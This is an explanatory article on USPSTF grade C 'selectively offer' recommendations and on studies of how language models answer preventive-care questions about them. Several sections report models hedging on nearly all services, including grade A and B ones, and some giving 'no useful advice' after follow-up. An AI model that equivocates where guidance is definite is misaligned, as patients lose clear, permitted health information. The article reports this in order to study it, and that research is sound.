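# How language models render USPSTF grade C "selectively offer" recommendations

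## What a grade C recommendation says

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel of volunteer experts that advises American clinicians on preventive care for people without symptoms. It assigns letter grades to its recommendations on screening tests, counseling and preventive medicines. Clinicians should offer services graded A or B and discourage those graded D. Grade C is harder to turn into an answer for a patient, because the Task Force gives it to services with a small benefit on average and leaves the choice in each case to professional judgment and the patient's preferences.

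Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) note in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* that many people intend to take their health questions to general-purpose language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A model can misstate a grade C recommendation in two opposite ways. It can flatten the recommendation into a plain yes or no, or it can hedge by avoiding any definite recommendation. If it hedges about every service alike, a patient cannot tell a grade C service from one that everyone in the group should have. To judge which of these happens, we need to know exactly what the Task Force means by a C. The meaning is less obvious than it looks, partly because the Task Force has changed it.

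The Department of Health and Human Services convened the first Task Force in 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025). The health secretary appoints its sixteen members for four-year terms. For each topic, the members consider a systematic review of the evidence, publish a draft for public comment, and then vote. Under the USPSTF procedure manual, two thirds of all members must vote for a recommendation before it becomes final. The process generally takes one to two years from choosing a topic to publishing the recommendation. The recommendations are advisory, so clinicians do not have to follow them and patients do not have to accept a recommended service.

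### Two judgments behind each letter

Each grade combines an estimate of a service's net benefit with a judgment of how well the evidence supports that estimate. Net benefit is the service's benefits minus its harms when clinicians provide it across a general primary care population. The Task Force rates it at one of four levels: substantial, moderate, small, and zero or negative.

*Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, a chapter of the USPSTF's 2008 manual, describes how the Task Force judges the size of a net benefit without a formula. Members estimate how many people in a hypothetical population would gain in specific ways over a given period, often five to ten years, and compare those gains with the harms. A death averted and a false alarm have no common unit, so members try to weigh them by "the general values of most people". They call the resulting assessment "inherently subjective".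 They also decline to fix a threshold between a small and a moderate net benefit, such as a number of people whom clinicians would have to screen to prevent one death. The Task Force does not consider financial cost when it assigns the grade.

Certainty is the Task Force's name for the likelihood that its assessment of net benefit is correct. High certainty usually requires consistent results from well-conducted studies in representative patients, so that future studies are unlikely to upset the conclusion. With moderate certainty the evidence is good enough to determine the effects of the service, but it has weaknesses (few studies, say, or inconsistent findings), and new research could still change the answer. With low certainty the evidence does not support an estimate at all. Krist, Wolff and colleagues (2018), in *Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, explain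 that the members assess certainty first and the size of the net benefit after it. The combination then fixes the letter:

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate net benefit | Small net benefit | Zero or negative net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force gives an I when the evidence is insufficient, and a C when it has high or moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. The letter C alone does not show which level of certainty applies. A drop from high to moderate certainty turns an A into a B but leaves a C unchanged. Reading a C as a sign of weak evidence therefore confuses certainty with the size of the benefit. This mistake is easy to make. In its own table of the grades, the Congressional Research Service describes a C as resting on "moderate certainty", where the Task Force has "at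 least moderate certainty".

The USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* currently defines grade C in two sentences. In the first, the Task Force "recommends selectively offering or providing this service to individual patients", with the choice resting on the clinician's professional judgment and what the patient prefers. In the second, it holds, with the certainty just mentioned, "that the net benefit is small". The Task Force also gives a suggestion for practice with each grade. For C, the suggestion is "Offer or provide this service for selected patients depending on individual circumstances." For A and B, it is simply to offer or provide the service.

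With a grade C, the Task Force recommends offering the service to some people but not to everyone, and it bases that advice on an estimate.

### Why a C is neither an I nor a D

Abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling of the body's main artery that usually causes no symptoms until it bursts, and it is then often fatal. An ultrasound scan can find it. In USPSTF's *Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* (2019), the scan receives four different grades for four groups of people:

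- B for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked
- C for men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked
- D for women who have never smoked and have no family history of aneurysm
- I for women aged 65 to 75 who have smoked or have a family history

The scan is the same each time, but its benefit varies, and so does how much is known about that benefit. Most of the evidence comes from four large randomized trials, in which nearly all the participants were men. Together, they showed 35 percent fewer deaths from aneurysms among people invited to a scan, or one death prevented for every 305 men screened. Smoking is the strongest predictor of having an aneurysm, so men who have never smoked stand to gain less from a scan. The Task Force concluded with moderate certainty that the net benefit for them is small.

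The Task Force reached no such conclusion for women who have smoked. Only one of the four trials included women, and it was too small to settle the matter. Krist and colleagues, writing before the 2019 statement, explain that the Task Force could not apply the result from male smokers to female smokers because aneurysms are less common in these women, the evidence about them was mixed, and no other data or logic filled the gap. The net benefit for them might be moderate, small or negative.

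A C differs from an I because the clinician can tell the patient roughly what to expect, which is a small benefit. Nobody can honestly do that under an I, and the Task Force suggests that patients who receive the service should understand the uncertainty about its benefits and harms. The Task Force calls an I a "statement" and reserves the word "recommendation" for grades A to D, so an I has no place on that scale. Some services have had both, such as counseling fair-skinned adults over 24 about sun exposure, which had an I in USPSTF's *Behavioral Counseling to Prevent Skin Cancer* (2012) and has had a C from the USPSTF since 2018. The change means that the Task Force now had an estimate of the counseling's effect, not that the counseling had improved.

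Calling the benefit of a grade C service "known" is imprecise when the certainty is only moderate, because by the Task Force's definition later evidence could then change the size of the effect or even its direction. Patients can still use the current estimate, even though it may be revised.

A grade D, like a C, means the Task Force had enough evidence to reach a conclusion. It has found, with moderate or high certainty, that the service has no net benefit or that its harms outweigh its benefits. It reached the latter judgment about aneurysm screening for women who have never smoked and have no family history. Clinicians are advised to discourage a D service by default, whereas a C service is worth offering to some patients. Small and zero net benefit are adjacent categories in the grid, and a service can move from one to the other. The PSA test for prostate cancer went from D to C in 2018,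 a change covered in AJMC's *USPSTF Recommends Patient Choice for Prostate Cancer Screening*.

### How to select the patients

The word "selectively" leaves open which patients to select. One answer is those who would want the service if they understood it. A decision is preference-sensitive when well-informed people reasonably differ about it because they value the outcomes differently. For example, two men who both understand the evidence may disagree about whether a slightly lower chance of dying from prostate cancer is worth a real risk of impotence. The usual method for such decisions is shared decision-making, a conversation in which clinician and patient reach a choice based on the evidence and the patient's values.

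The Task Force judges net benefit by weighing benefits against harms using the values it attributes to most people, which a particular patient may not share. According to the 2008 manual, it will often suggest shared decision-making when individual preferences vary enough that they could change the balance. USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2018) goes further, stating that whether the overall net benefit of PSA testing is small depends on how each man weighs the specific benefits and harms. In a case like this, "small" describes the test and a set of values together more than it describes the test alone.

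Preferences are only part of the basis for selection, and in some grade C recommendations they seem to be the lesser part. For people aged 76 to 85, the USPSTF's *Colorectal Cancer* (2021) recommends that clinician and patient consider overall health and prior screening history as well as preferences. People who have never been screened are more likely to benefit, while those who have had adequate screening generally gain few additional years of life from continuing. A man who has never smoked has twice the risk of an aneurysm if a parent or sibling has had one. In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease*, the people more likely to benefit are those who have no increased risk of bleeding and are willing to take a pill every day. "It is up to you" therefore conveys only part of a typical grade C recommendation. It leaves out professional judgment, which is also in the definition, and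 patients can't weigh a risk such as bleeding unless someone tells them about it.

### Three wordings for one letter

The Task Force has changed the advice that goes with a grade C. In the early 2000s, a C was an abstention. Under USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language*, it meant that the Task Force "makes no recommendation for or against routine provision" of the service. The members had at least fair evidence that the service could improve health, but found the balance of benefits and harms "too close to justify a general recommendation". The Task Force dates this position to 1998.

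In May 2007 the Task Force changed its methods and its grade definitions. The live website no longer has the C wording that followed, but an archived copy of USPSTF's *Grade Definitions After May 2007* does. For recommendations voted on after that month, a C meant that the Task Force "recommends against routinely providing the service", although there might be considerations in favor of providing it to an individual patient. The suggestion for practice was to offer the service only if such considerations supported it. The underlying estimate, at least moderate certainty of a small net benefit, was worded exactly as it is now, but the advice to clinicians was nearly the reverse of today's.

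The present wording, "selectively offering or providing", applies to recommendations voted on after July 2012. The Task Force explains the change only in general terms, saying that clinicians and other readers need to see how strong a recommendation is to judge how much it matters. It does not explicitly say why it replaced advice against routine provision with advice in favor of selective provision. It says the essence of the grade has stayed the same, since in every version the balance is close and the net benefit small, and adds that grade C recommendations are "particularly sensitive to patient values and circumstances" and will typically call for an informed conversation. This claim of continuity seems right about the evidence behind the grade, but it understates the change in the advice. A clinician following the 2007 text would start from not offering the service, while one following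 the present text starts by asking which patients should have it.

Text under all three wordings is still online, where developers may collect it to train language models or a model may retrieve it in a web search. Colorectal screening at ages 76 to 85, for example, has been grade C under each wording. The summary for this age group in *Screening for Colorectal Cancer*, an older Task Force statement on the American Academy of Family Physicians website, is "Do not screen routinely." In 2016 the Task Force called the decision an individual one, and in 2021 it recommended that clinicians selectively offer screening. A model that answers "the Task Force recommends against routine screening at your age" may therefore be repeating a real but outdated recommendation.

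Another difficulty is that readers cannot tell which grade the phrase "against routinely" stands for unless a date or letter grade accompanies it. Before May 2007, it belonged to grade D, under which the Task Force "recommends against routinely providing" a service to people without symptoms. After May 2007, the same words defined grade C. The 2019 aneurysm statement again uses similar wording for a D, recommending "against routine screening" for women who have never smoked.

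The Task Force's own site can make the original 2007 wording of grade C seem much closer to today's than it was. Its table of the definitions "after May 2007" has a different text for grade C, under a note that the statement is "undergoing revision". In that version, clinicians may provide the service to selected patients, though most people without symptoms are likely to get only a small benefit from it.

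### The eight grade C recommendations

Grade C recommendations are rare. Johnson and Gaissmaier collected all 142 recommendations on the Task Force's website as of May 13, 2025, including I statements, and found 14 with an A, 40 with a B, 8 with a C (under 6 percent), 22 with a D and 58 with an I. A model could misstate every grade C recommendation and still agree with the Task Force on the other 134, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model states grade C recommendations correctly.

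Task Force statements from 2018 to 2024 contain eight grade C recommendations, which matches that count:

| Service | Group with grade C | Year | Other grades in the same statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA test for prostate cancer | Men aged 55 to 69 | 2018 | D at 70 and over |
| Counseling on sun exposure to prevent skin cancer | Adults over 24 with fair skin | 2018 | B from 6 months to 24 years |
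| Ultrasound for abdominal aortic aneurysm | Men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked | 2019 | B, D and I for other groups |
| Colorectal cancer screening | Adults aged 76 to 85 | 2021 | A at 50 to 75; B at 45 to 49 |
| Starting low-dose aspirin to prevent cardiovascular disease | Adults aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year risk of 10% or more | 2022 | D at 60 and over |
| Statin to prevent cardiovascular disease | Adults aged 40 to 75 with a risk factor and a ten-year risk of 7.5% to under 10% | 2022 | B at a risk of 10% or more; I at 76 and over |
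| Counseling on diet and physical activity | Adults without known cardiovascular risk factors | 2022 | None |
| Multifactorial interventions to prevent falls | Adults 65 and over, living in the community, at increased risk of falls | 2024 | B for another intervention |

The set has probably changed little since then. *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force at a Crossroads* (ahsituationreport, 2026) lists only five new recommendations in 2025 and none in 2026 by the time it was written. However, the Task Force marks its prostate cancer recommendation as under revision.

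Only four of the eight, those on aneurysm, colorectal cancer, statins and sun exposure, use the words "selectively offer" in the recommendation itself. The recommendations on PSA testing and aspirin say the decision should be "an individual one". The falls prevention recommendation and USPSTF's *Behavioral Counseling Interventions to Promote a Healthy Diet and Physical Activity* (2022) tell clinicians to "individualize" the decision. These phrases all express the same grade, but the grade alone does not settle what a clinician should do when the patient has no preference, which depends on the individual statement. The Task Force explicitly says that clinicians should not screen men who express no preference for PSA testing, while its recommendation on colorectal screening has no such rule.

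Some of the groups in the table are narrow. Most of the eight services have a different grade for somebody slightly older, younger or sicker. PSA testing goes from C to D at 70, and colorectal screening goes from A to C at 76. The two drug recommendations depend on ten-year cardiovascular risk, a calculated estimate of the chance of an event such as a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and their groups overlap. For a 55-year-old smoker with an estimated risk of 12 percent, the USPSTF recommendation on statins gives a grade B, meaning the person should get a prescription. USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) gives a C for starting aspirin in the same person. If the estimate were 8 percent, the statin would have the C and the aspirin recommendation would not apply. A question such as "should I take a statin?" therefore can't be matched to a grade without the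 person's age, risk factors and estimated ten-year risk.

The difference between a B and a C also affects what a patient pays. The Affordable Care Act requires most private health plans to cover services with a grade of A or B without a copayment or deductible. The requirement does not apply to grade C services, so a plan may charge for them or not cover them. For example, most private plans must cover a statin at no charge for the 55-year-old smoker if the smoker's risk is 12 percent, but this federal requirement does not apply if the risk is 8 percent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Task Force does not make its recommendations to create coverage requirements, and that other agencies oversee those requirements.

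## The case that models reduce grade C to a yes or a no

People tend to ask chatbots yes-or-no questions about preventive care, such as "Should I have a PSA test?" A plain yes or no comes close to the Task Force's answer for a grade A, B or D service, but the answer for a grade C service needs conditions. A reply of one or two sentences has little room for them, and a reply without them looks more direct and helpful to the person who asked.

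Shortening also distorts a C more than the other grades, because its meaning depends heavily on one adverb. The current recommendation reads like a B without "selectively", and the 2007 advice against routinely providing the service reads like a D without "routinely". A model that drops qualifiers could therefore get a C wrong in either direction, depending on which text it draws on.

Suppose a 60-year-old man asks about the PSA test and a model replies that men aged 55 to 69 should have it. He may go ahead without hearing that the test can lead to treatment that leaves him impotent, and without anyone asking what he prefers. Or suppose a 70-year-old man who has never smoked asks about a scan for aortic aneurysm, and the model replies that the scan is for men who have smoked. If his father had an aneurysm, a clinician might well offer him the scan, but the reply gives him no reason to mention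 his father.

Flattening means giving everyone in the group the same yes or no before anyone has asked about the factors the choice depends on. A yes or no is not always a mistake, because a clinician and patient who have discussed a grade C service will end with one or the other.

### Qualifiers lost in summaries

There is good evidence that many models drop qualifiers when they summarize medical research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients became a claim about patients in general, by changing the past tense to the present, or by turning a finding into a recommendation.

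Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When models summarized the same abstracts, such conclusions appeared in 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, and 46 of DeepSeek's. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with specialists who summarize new research for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'.

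Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were. Setting models to produce their least random output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. But most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesize that training is part of the cause. Human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged or complicated ones, and models trained on those ratings would then learn to leave out the complications.

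The most frequent change was the loss of a quantity, which in a grade C recommendation would turn "selected patients" into "patients". Turning findings into advice was rare. In the four older models, for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown, it happened in 1.5 to 3 percent of summaries after a plain request, and the opposite change was slightly more common. So the study supports the idea that models drop the limits on a statement, but gives much less support to the idea that they tend to add advice where the source gives none.

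A model may lose still more if it reads only the top of a document. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model on a small set of journals. In some fields, the model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Task Force statements have a similar layout, opening with a short recommendation and explaining further down who is likely to benefit.

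### Correct advice in too firm a tone

The strongest evidence that models flatten recommendations comes from a test using clinical guidelines. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, wrote a short patient case for each of the 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2 and asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether each answer's content agreed with the guideline and whether its wording fitted the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

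The content agreed in 54 of the 59 answers (91.5 percent), but the wording fitted in only 44 (74.6 percent). Most of the trouble was with weak recommendations, which guideline panels use when the evidence is uncertain or patients' values vary:

| Strength of recommendation | Content agreed | Wording fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 of 44 | 38 of 44 |
| Weak | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The last column adds up to 43 rather than 44, but the error is too small to affect the result. At least nine of the fifteen answers about weak recommendations had the right content but the wrong tone. Typically, they told doctors that they "should" or "must" do something the panel had only suggested. These answers would have passed a test that checked only content. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), by contrast, a model's wrong answers about heart guidelines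 clustered in the weak recommendations.

Maida and colleagues then repeated the cases, instructing the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The wording now fitted in 56 of 59 answers. The instruction did not state how strong any recommendation was, so the model must have been able to work that out or look it up. This suggests that much of the flattening came from how the model normally phrases answers, and less from a lack of information about the guideline. A vaguer instruction may not help. When Peters and Chin-Yee instructed models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled.

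The result calls for caution because the specialists knew the strength of each recommendation when they judged the wording, and the model answered each case only once. A weak recommendation also differs from a C because it can rest on poor evidence, which a C cannot. The specialists scored strength and evidence together, so some of the ten failures may be answers that overstated the evidence rather than a small benefit. Still, a weak recommendation resembles a C in what matters most here, since both leave room for patients to choose differently, and GPT-5.2's answers usually did not.

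Flattening can also affect only part of an answer. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) put 54 cases on colorectal screening and follow-up to ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries. Depending on the country, between 41 and 63 percent of the English answers fully agreed with local guidelines or specialists. In several cases, the headings were worded more confidently than the advice beneath them. Zeng and colleagues do not count how often this happened, but it matters for measuring flattening, because a rater who reads the whole answer will find qualifications that a patient skimming it would miss.

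### Divided physicians and uniform models

Researchers can also look for flattening by asking models a question that divides physicians, as a grade C service often does, and checking whether the models' answers divide as well. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, using a survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered in 2017.

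The survey described two patients, both smokers with obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Each patient had one 40-minute visit and one visit for a minor illness that left five minutes for prevention. For each visit, the physicians rated how likely they were to discuss each of twelve or thirteen preventive services, on a scale from 1 to 5. Avnat and colleagues gave the same survey to seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model answered as 137 simulated physicians, whose ages, working hours and kinds of practice were drawn to resemble those of the original group. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as choosing the service.

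When at least three quarters of the physicians chose a service, or at most one quarter did, the models' answers agreed with theirs in 197 of 210 comparisons (94 percent). When the physicians were more evenly split, the answers agreed in only 30 of 140 (21 percent).

The counts for advice on diet, exercise and weight help explain the lower figure. In the five-minute visits, 46 to 62 of the 137 physicians chose each of these services. Two DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose them once in 2,055 simulated answers. GPT-5-mini came closest to the physicians, with 37 to 45 of its 137 personas choosing each service. The models' ratings also generally varied less than the physicians' ratings. For the first patient's short visit, the median standard deviation was 0.55 across all the groups tested, compared with 1.39 for the physicians.

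A patient's chance of hearing about diet in a short visit depended on which physician they saw, whereas most of these models would almost never have mentioned it. If models treat grade C services the same way, they would give nearly everyone the same answer to a question that clinicians decide differently for different people, and that answer would look like settled medical opinion.

That is a big assumption, because every service in the survey had a grade A or B when the physicians answered it, meaning the Task Force already recommended offering it. The physicians disagreed about how to spend a few minutes, not about whether a small benefit is worth its harms to a particular patient. The list included daily aspirin, which now has a grade C for some adults, but Avnat and colleagues told the models to follow the standards of May 2017.

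The simulated physicians were also one model run 137 times, each time with a different age and job description, so their opinions were not independent and some loss of variety is to be expected. Uniform answers can still be correct for a grade C recommendation. A model that told every 60-year-old man that the PSA test is his own choice, and explained the benefits and harms, would be both uniform and right, but the survey's rating scale could not record that answer.

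### The grade C cases in screening tests

Researchers have also tested chatbots directly on PSA testing and colorectal screening. Many of these tests cannot show whether a model reduces grade C to a yes or a no, because they score answers only as right or wrong.

The clearest example is an advice tool for PSA testing. Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, built a system that looks up passages in European and American urology guidelines and passes them to a language model. They ran it five times on 44 invented cases. It agreed with the guidelines in 210 of 220 answers (95.5 percent), while junior clinicians scored 62.3 percent from memory and 74.1 percent with reference material. Tung and colleagues marked every answer correct or incorrect, and they sorted the cases of men seeking screening into "recommended" and "not recommended".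 They note that both guidelines make shared decision-making a key component, yet the scoring had no category for it. A tool could apparently get full marks without mentioning the man's preferences. The high score is good evidence that the system can apply age limits and testing intervals, but very little evidence of how faithfully it conveys a choice.

Two older tests do include cases that the Task Force graded C. In July 2023, a group led from McMaster University in Canada put nine patient cases on colorectal screening to ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Google Bard and Claude 2, once as a doctor and once as a patient. Four of the cases were people at average risk, whom the researchers could compare with the Task Force's recommendations. In the doctor's version, ChatGPT and Bard agreed with the Task Force on three of the four, Bing Chat on two and Claude 2 on one. These totals mix the grades together,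 but the published results for each case make it possible to separate them. Each row below covers eight answers, two from each chatbot:

| Patient's age | Task Force grade | Agreed | No useful advice | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | None (screening starts at 45) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 49 | B | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 53 | A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 77 | C | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Every chatbot answered correctly for the 53-year-old patient. For the 77-year-old, the chatbots usually gave no useful advice, even though the researchers followed up any reply that was only a disclaimer with messages such as "Tell me based on what you know". Only Claude 2 made a clear error, telling the patient that they qualified for screening.

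Claude 2 also gave both a no and a yes in the case of a 77-year-old whose son had developed colorectal cancer at 59, telling the doctor that the patient did not qualify and the patient that they did. The researchers scored that case against a different guideline, so it is not a clear test of how the model handles a grade C.

Even the case of the 77-year-old at average risk is hard to interpret. The researchers counted a referral to a doctor as a failure to follow the guideline, although a C calls for professional judgment. They also describe patients of this age as past the age for screening, so they may have treated the C as a no when scoring. If so, the two ChatGPT answers they counted as agreeing with the Task Force could also have reduced the C to a no.

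*Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?* (2025) reports the other test, from March 2024. Nickel, Ayre and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, about the benefits and harms of breast and prostate screening. Some questions gave the person's age. Specialists checked the answers against 60 points from the Task Force's statements and found 43 in complete agreement. The paper reports results by age, not by grade, but two of the ages fall within a grade C recommendation: 45 for breast screening (under the 2016 statement, since replaced) and 60 for prostate screening.

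The answer about breast screening at 45 agreed with the checklist on all nine points, including the advice to make an informed decision. The answer about prostate screening at 60 agreed on seven of ten. It covered shared decision-making and the main harms, including impotence and incontinence, but left out both benefits on the checklist: fewer deaths from prostate cancer and fewer cancers that spread. This is a subtler way to turn a C into a no, because the man is told that the choice is his but is given reasons only against screening. Nickel and colleagues asked ChatGPT about benefits and harms, not whether to be screened, so it is unknown whether it would have given him a verdict.

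Model advice on aspirin and statins has been studied even less. The closest test, *Large language models to develop evidence-based strategies* (2025), rated ChatGPT-4o's advice on preventing heart attacks as accurate on 15 of 20 items but gave no separate result for people in a grade C group.

The evidence that recent models reduce grade C to a yes or a no comes mostly from material that resembles a C, especially the weak endoscopy recommendations that GPT-5.2 worded too firmly. The evidence from actual grade C recommendations consists of ten answers from chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Only one of the ten clearly gave a wrong verdict. Five gave no useful advice, which is closer to the equivocation that Johnson and Gaissmaier often found when they tested all 142 recommendations.

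## The case that models make most recommendations sound like grade C

When Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 35 language models on the Task Force's 142 recommendations, the models agreed with the Task Force most often on grade C. Most of the models' answers hedged, whatever the grade, which probably explains the result, because a model that hedges about everything will agree with a grade C recommendation by accident.

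### How the test worked

Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 28 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI in the late spring and early summer of 2025. A year later they tested ten models, three of which were among the original 28. They chose these from each company's newest or best-performing models, so the later results partly reflect the choice of stronger models.

For each recommendation, GPT-4o wrote a question from an imaginary person in the group the recommendation covers. For the aneurysm scan in men who have smoked, the question might come from a 70-year-old who wants to know whether he should have it. Johnson and Gaissmaier had a model write the questions so that their own phrasing would not bias the results, but this also means that no question came from a real patient.

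They then put each question inside a fixed message. In it, an imaginary user asked for "non-binding, hypothetical advice" and promised to make their own decision "based on additional information", then repeated both points after the question. The models received these messages one at a time and gave 3,976 answers in the first wave and 1,420 in the second.

Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rated each answer as matching or not matching the Task Force's recommendation, with no option for a partial match. It rated every answer twice, and the main results include only the answers on which the two ratings agreed (3,756 in 2025 and 1,375 in 2026).

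In a separate step, the same model sorted the answers into four categories: recommending the service, recommending against it, hedging, and stating that information or evidence is lacking. Hedging includes both answers that equivocate and answers that encourage the user to look for more information or consult somebody. An answer can therefore match the Task Force's recommendation in one step and count as a hedge in the other.

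### Agreement by grade

Concordance is the share of answers that the rater judged to match the official recommendation. It rose between the waves for every grade:

| Task Force grade | Recommendations | Concordance, 2025 | Concordance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |
| All | 142 | 55.1% | 67.7% |

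The rise seems to come from newer models, since the three tested in both waves barely changed. GPT-4.1, for example, matched 59.4 percent of the time in 2025 and 60.4 percent in 2026. The best score rose from 66.9 percent in the first wave, by a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 87.8 percent in the second, by Claude Opus 4.8.

Grade C's lead over grade A was small in 2026. Ten models answered eight questions about grade C services, and the 94.9 percent is 75 matches in 79 answers. Two more mismatches would have put C below A. The lead was wider in 2025, but both years' figures are based on the same eight recommendations, so a single question that every model got wrong would have lowered either figure by about twelve points.

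Johnson and Gaissmaier say the pattern is puzzling at first, because a recommendation that depends on judgment and preference should be hard for a model to reproduce. They looked for the reason in the four-way sorting.

### Hedging with and without an invitation

The rater classified 3,824 of 3,902 answers (98 percent) as hedging in 2025 and 1,147 of 1,354 (84.7 percent) in 2026. These totals exclude answers that it classified differently on its two readings.

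At these rates, the models must be hedging about services graded A, B or D, on which the Task Force takes a definite position, as well as those with a C or insufficient evidence. The 28 models of 2025 gave 2,128 answers about A, B and D services. Across all grades, only 78 answers were not classed as hedging, and the rater was inconsistent about another 74. Even if all 152 were about A, B or D services, the models hedged in the other 1,976 of the 2,128 answers, or 93 percent. The same calculation for 2026 gives a minimum of 487 out of 760, or 64 percent.

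I statements make up 41 percent of the test. By the same reasoning, at least 1,472 of the 1,624 answers about them in 2025 also counted as hedges, even though the sorting had a category for them. If a patient asks about an I service and the model replies that the choice depends on their circumstances and they should ask their doctor, the patient may well assume that the benefits and harms are known and roughly balanced, which is closer to a C.

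However, the message itself encouraged hedging, because a user who asks for hypothetical advice and promises to gather more information more or less implies that a definite answer is unnecessary. In 2026 Johnson and Gaissmaier therefore also sent the ten models the questions without the disclaimer. Hedging fell to 667 of 1,313 answers (50.8 percent). Most of the other prompts they tried also reduced hedging, though never below half of the answers.

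Few people would put such a disclaimer before a health question, so 50.8 percent is probably the better estimate of how those ten models answer ordinary users. Nobody sent the bare questions to the 28 first-wave models, so it is unclear how much of their 98 percent came from the wording.

The lower figure weakens the case considerably. Grades C and I together account for 66 of the 142 recommendations, or 46.5 percent. A model that hedged on those and answered plainly on everything else would have a hedging rate only about four points below the observed 50.8 percent. It would still blur the difference between a C and an I, but it would not make an A or a B sound optional. The pooled rate doesn't show whether the 2026 models came close to this pattern or hedged on about half of the services in every grade.

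### Breastfeeding counseling as a personal choice

One answer from the first wave shows how a recommendation can sound like a grade C. An imaginary pregnant woman asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet about counseling to support breastfeeding. The model described the usual forms of counseling and their potential benefits, such as more confidence and a better chance of starting and continuing to breastfeed. It then called the decision "personal" and listed factors it might depend on, including what she already knew, whether this was her first pregnancy, her breastfeeding goals and how much time she had. It ended by encouraging her to talk to her healthcare provider about what would help her most.

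The USPSTF gives breastfeeding counseling a grade B in *Breastfeeding* (2025), concluding with moderate certainty that the net benefit is moderate. It recommends that clinicians provide the counseling, or refer patients to it, during pregnancy and after birth, and wants it to be "readily accessible for all patients". The Task Force reviewed 90 trials with more than 49,000 women and their infants. Only seven trials reported on harms, and most of those found none, although women who received counseling in one trial felt more anxious and less confident.

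A woman reading the model's answer would not learn that the Task Force recommends the counseling for every pregnant woman, except those with a medical reason not to breastfeed. No single sentence in the answer is badly wrong, since a woman may decline any service and set her own goals, but the factors it lists could mislead her. If she is unsure whether she wants to breastfeed, she might conclude from the mention of "goals" that the counseling is meant for other people. The Task Force's exploratory analyses suggest instead that counseling may work better for women who did not at first intend to breastfeed.

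The rater judged this answer a match. Johnson and Gaissmaier explain that, with only two options, its discussion of benefits was enough to fit a B. In the four-way sorting, the same answer counted as a hedge, and they note that its appeal to clinical judgment and personal goals would have suited a C just as well.

### What a hedged answer reveals

Suppose a patient remembers only that a model's answer hedged. How likely is it that the service has a grade C? Before the patient asks, the chance that a recommendation picked at random from the 142 has a C is 8 in 142, or 5.6 percent. If the model hedges about everything, its hedge adds no information and the chance stays at 5.6 percent. If it hedges less often, Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

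P(C | hedge) = P(hedge | C) × P(C) / P(hedge)

Here P(hedge | C) is the share of answers about grade C services that hedge, and P(hedge) is the share of all answers that do. The first of these cannot be more than 1, so the result can be no higher than 0.056 divided by the overall hedging rate:

| Test | Answers that hedged | Highest chance that a hedged answer concerns a C |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with disclaimer | 98.0% | 5.7% |
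| 2026, with disclaimer | 84.7% | 6.7% |
| 2026, without disclaimer | 50.8% | 11.1% |

The last row is easy to check by counting. A model that answers all 142 bare questions and hedges in 50.8 percent of them gives about 72 hedged answers, and no more than 8 of those can be about grade C services. Even in the most favorable case, a hedged answer is only about twice as likely as the average answer to concern a grade C service, and about eight in nine hedged answers concern some other grade.

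These ceilings assume that the models hedged on every grade C question, which is the most generous assumption possible, and that the answers the rater sorted inconsistently had the usual mix of grades. If none of those answers concerned a grade C recommendation, the last ceiling would be 12.0 percent. The hedging rates are pooled across the tested models, so a single model that hedged more selectively could do much better.

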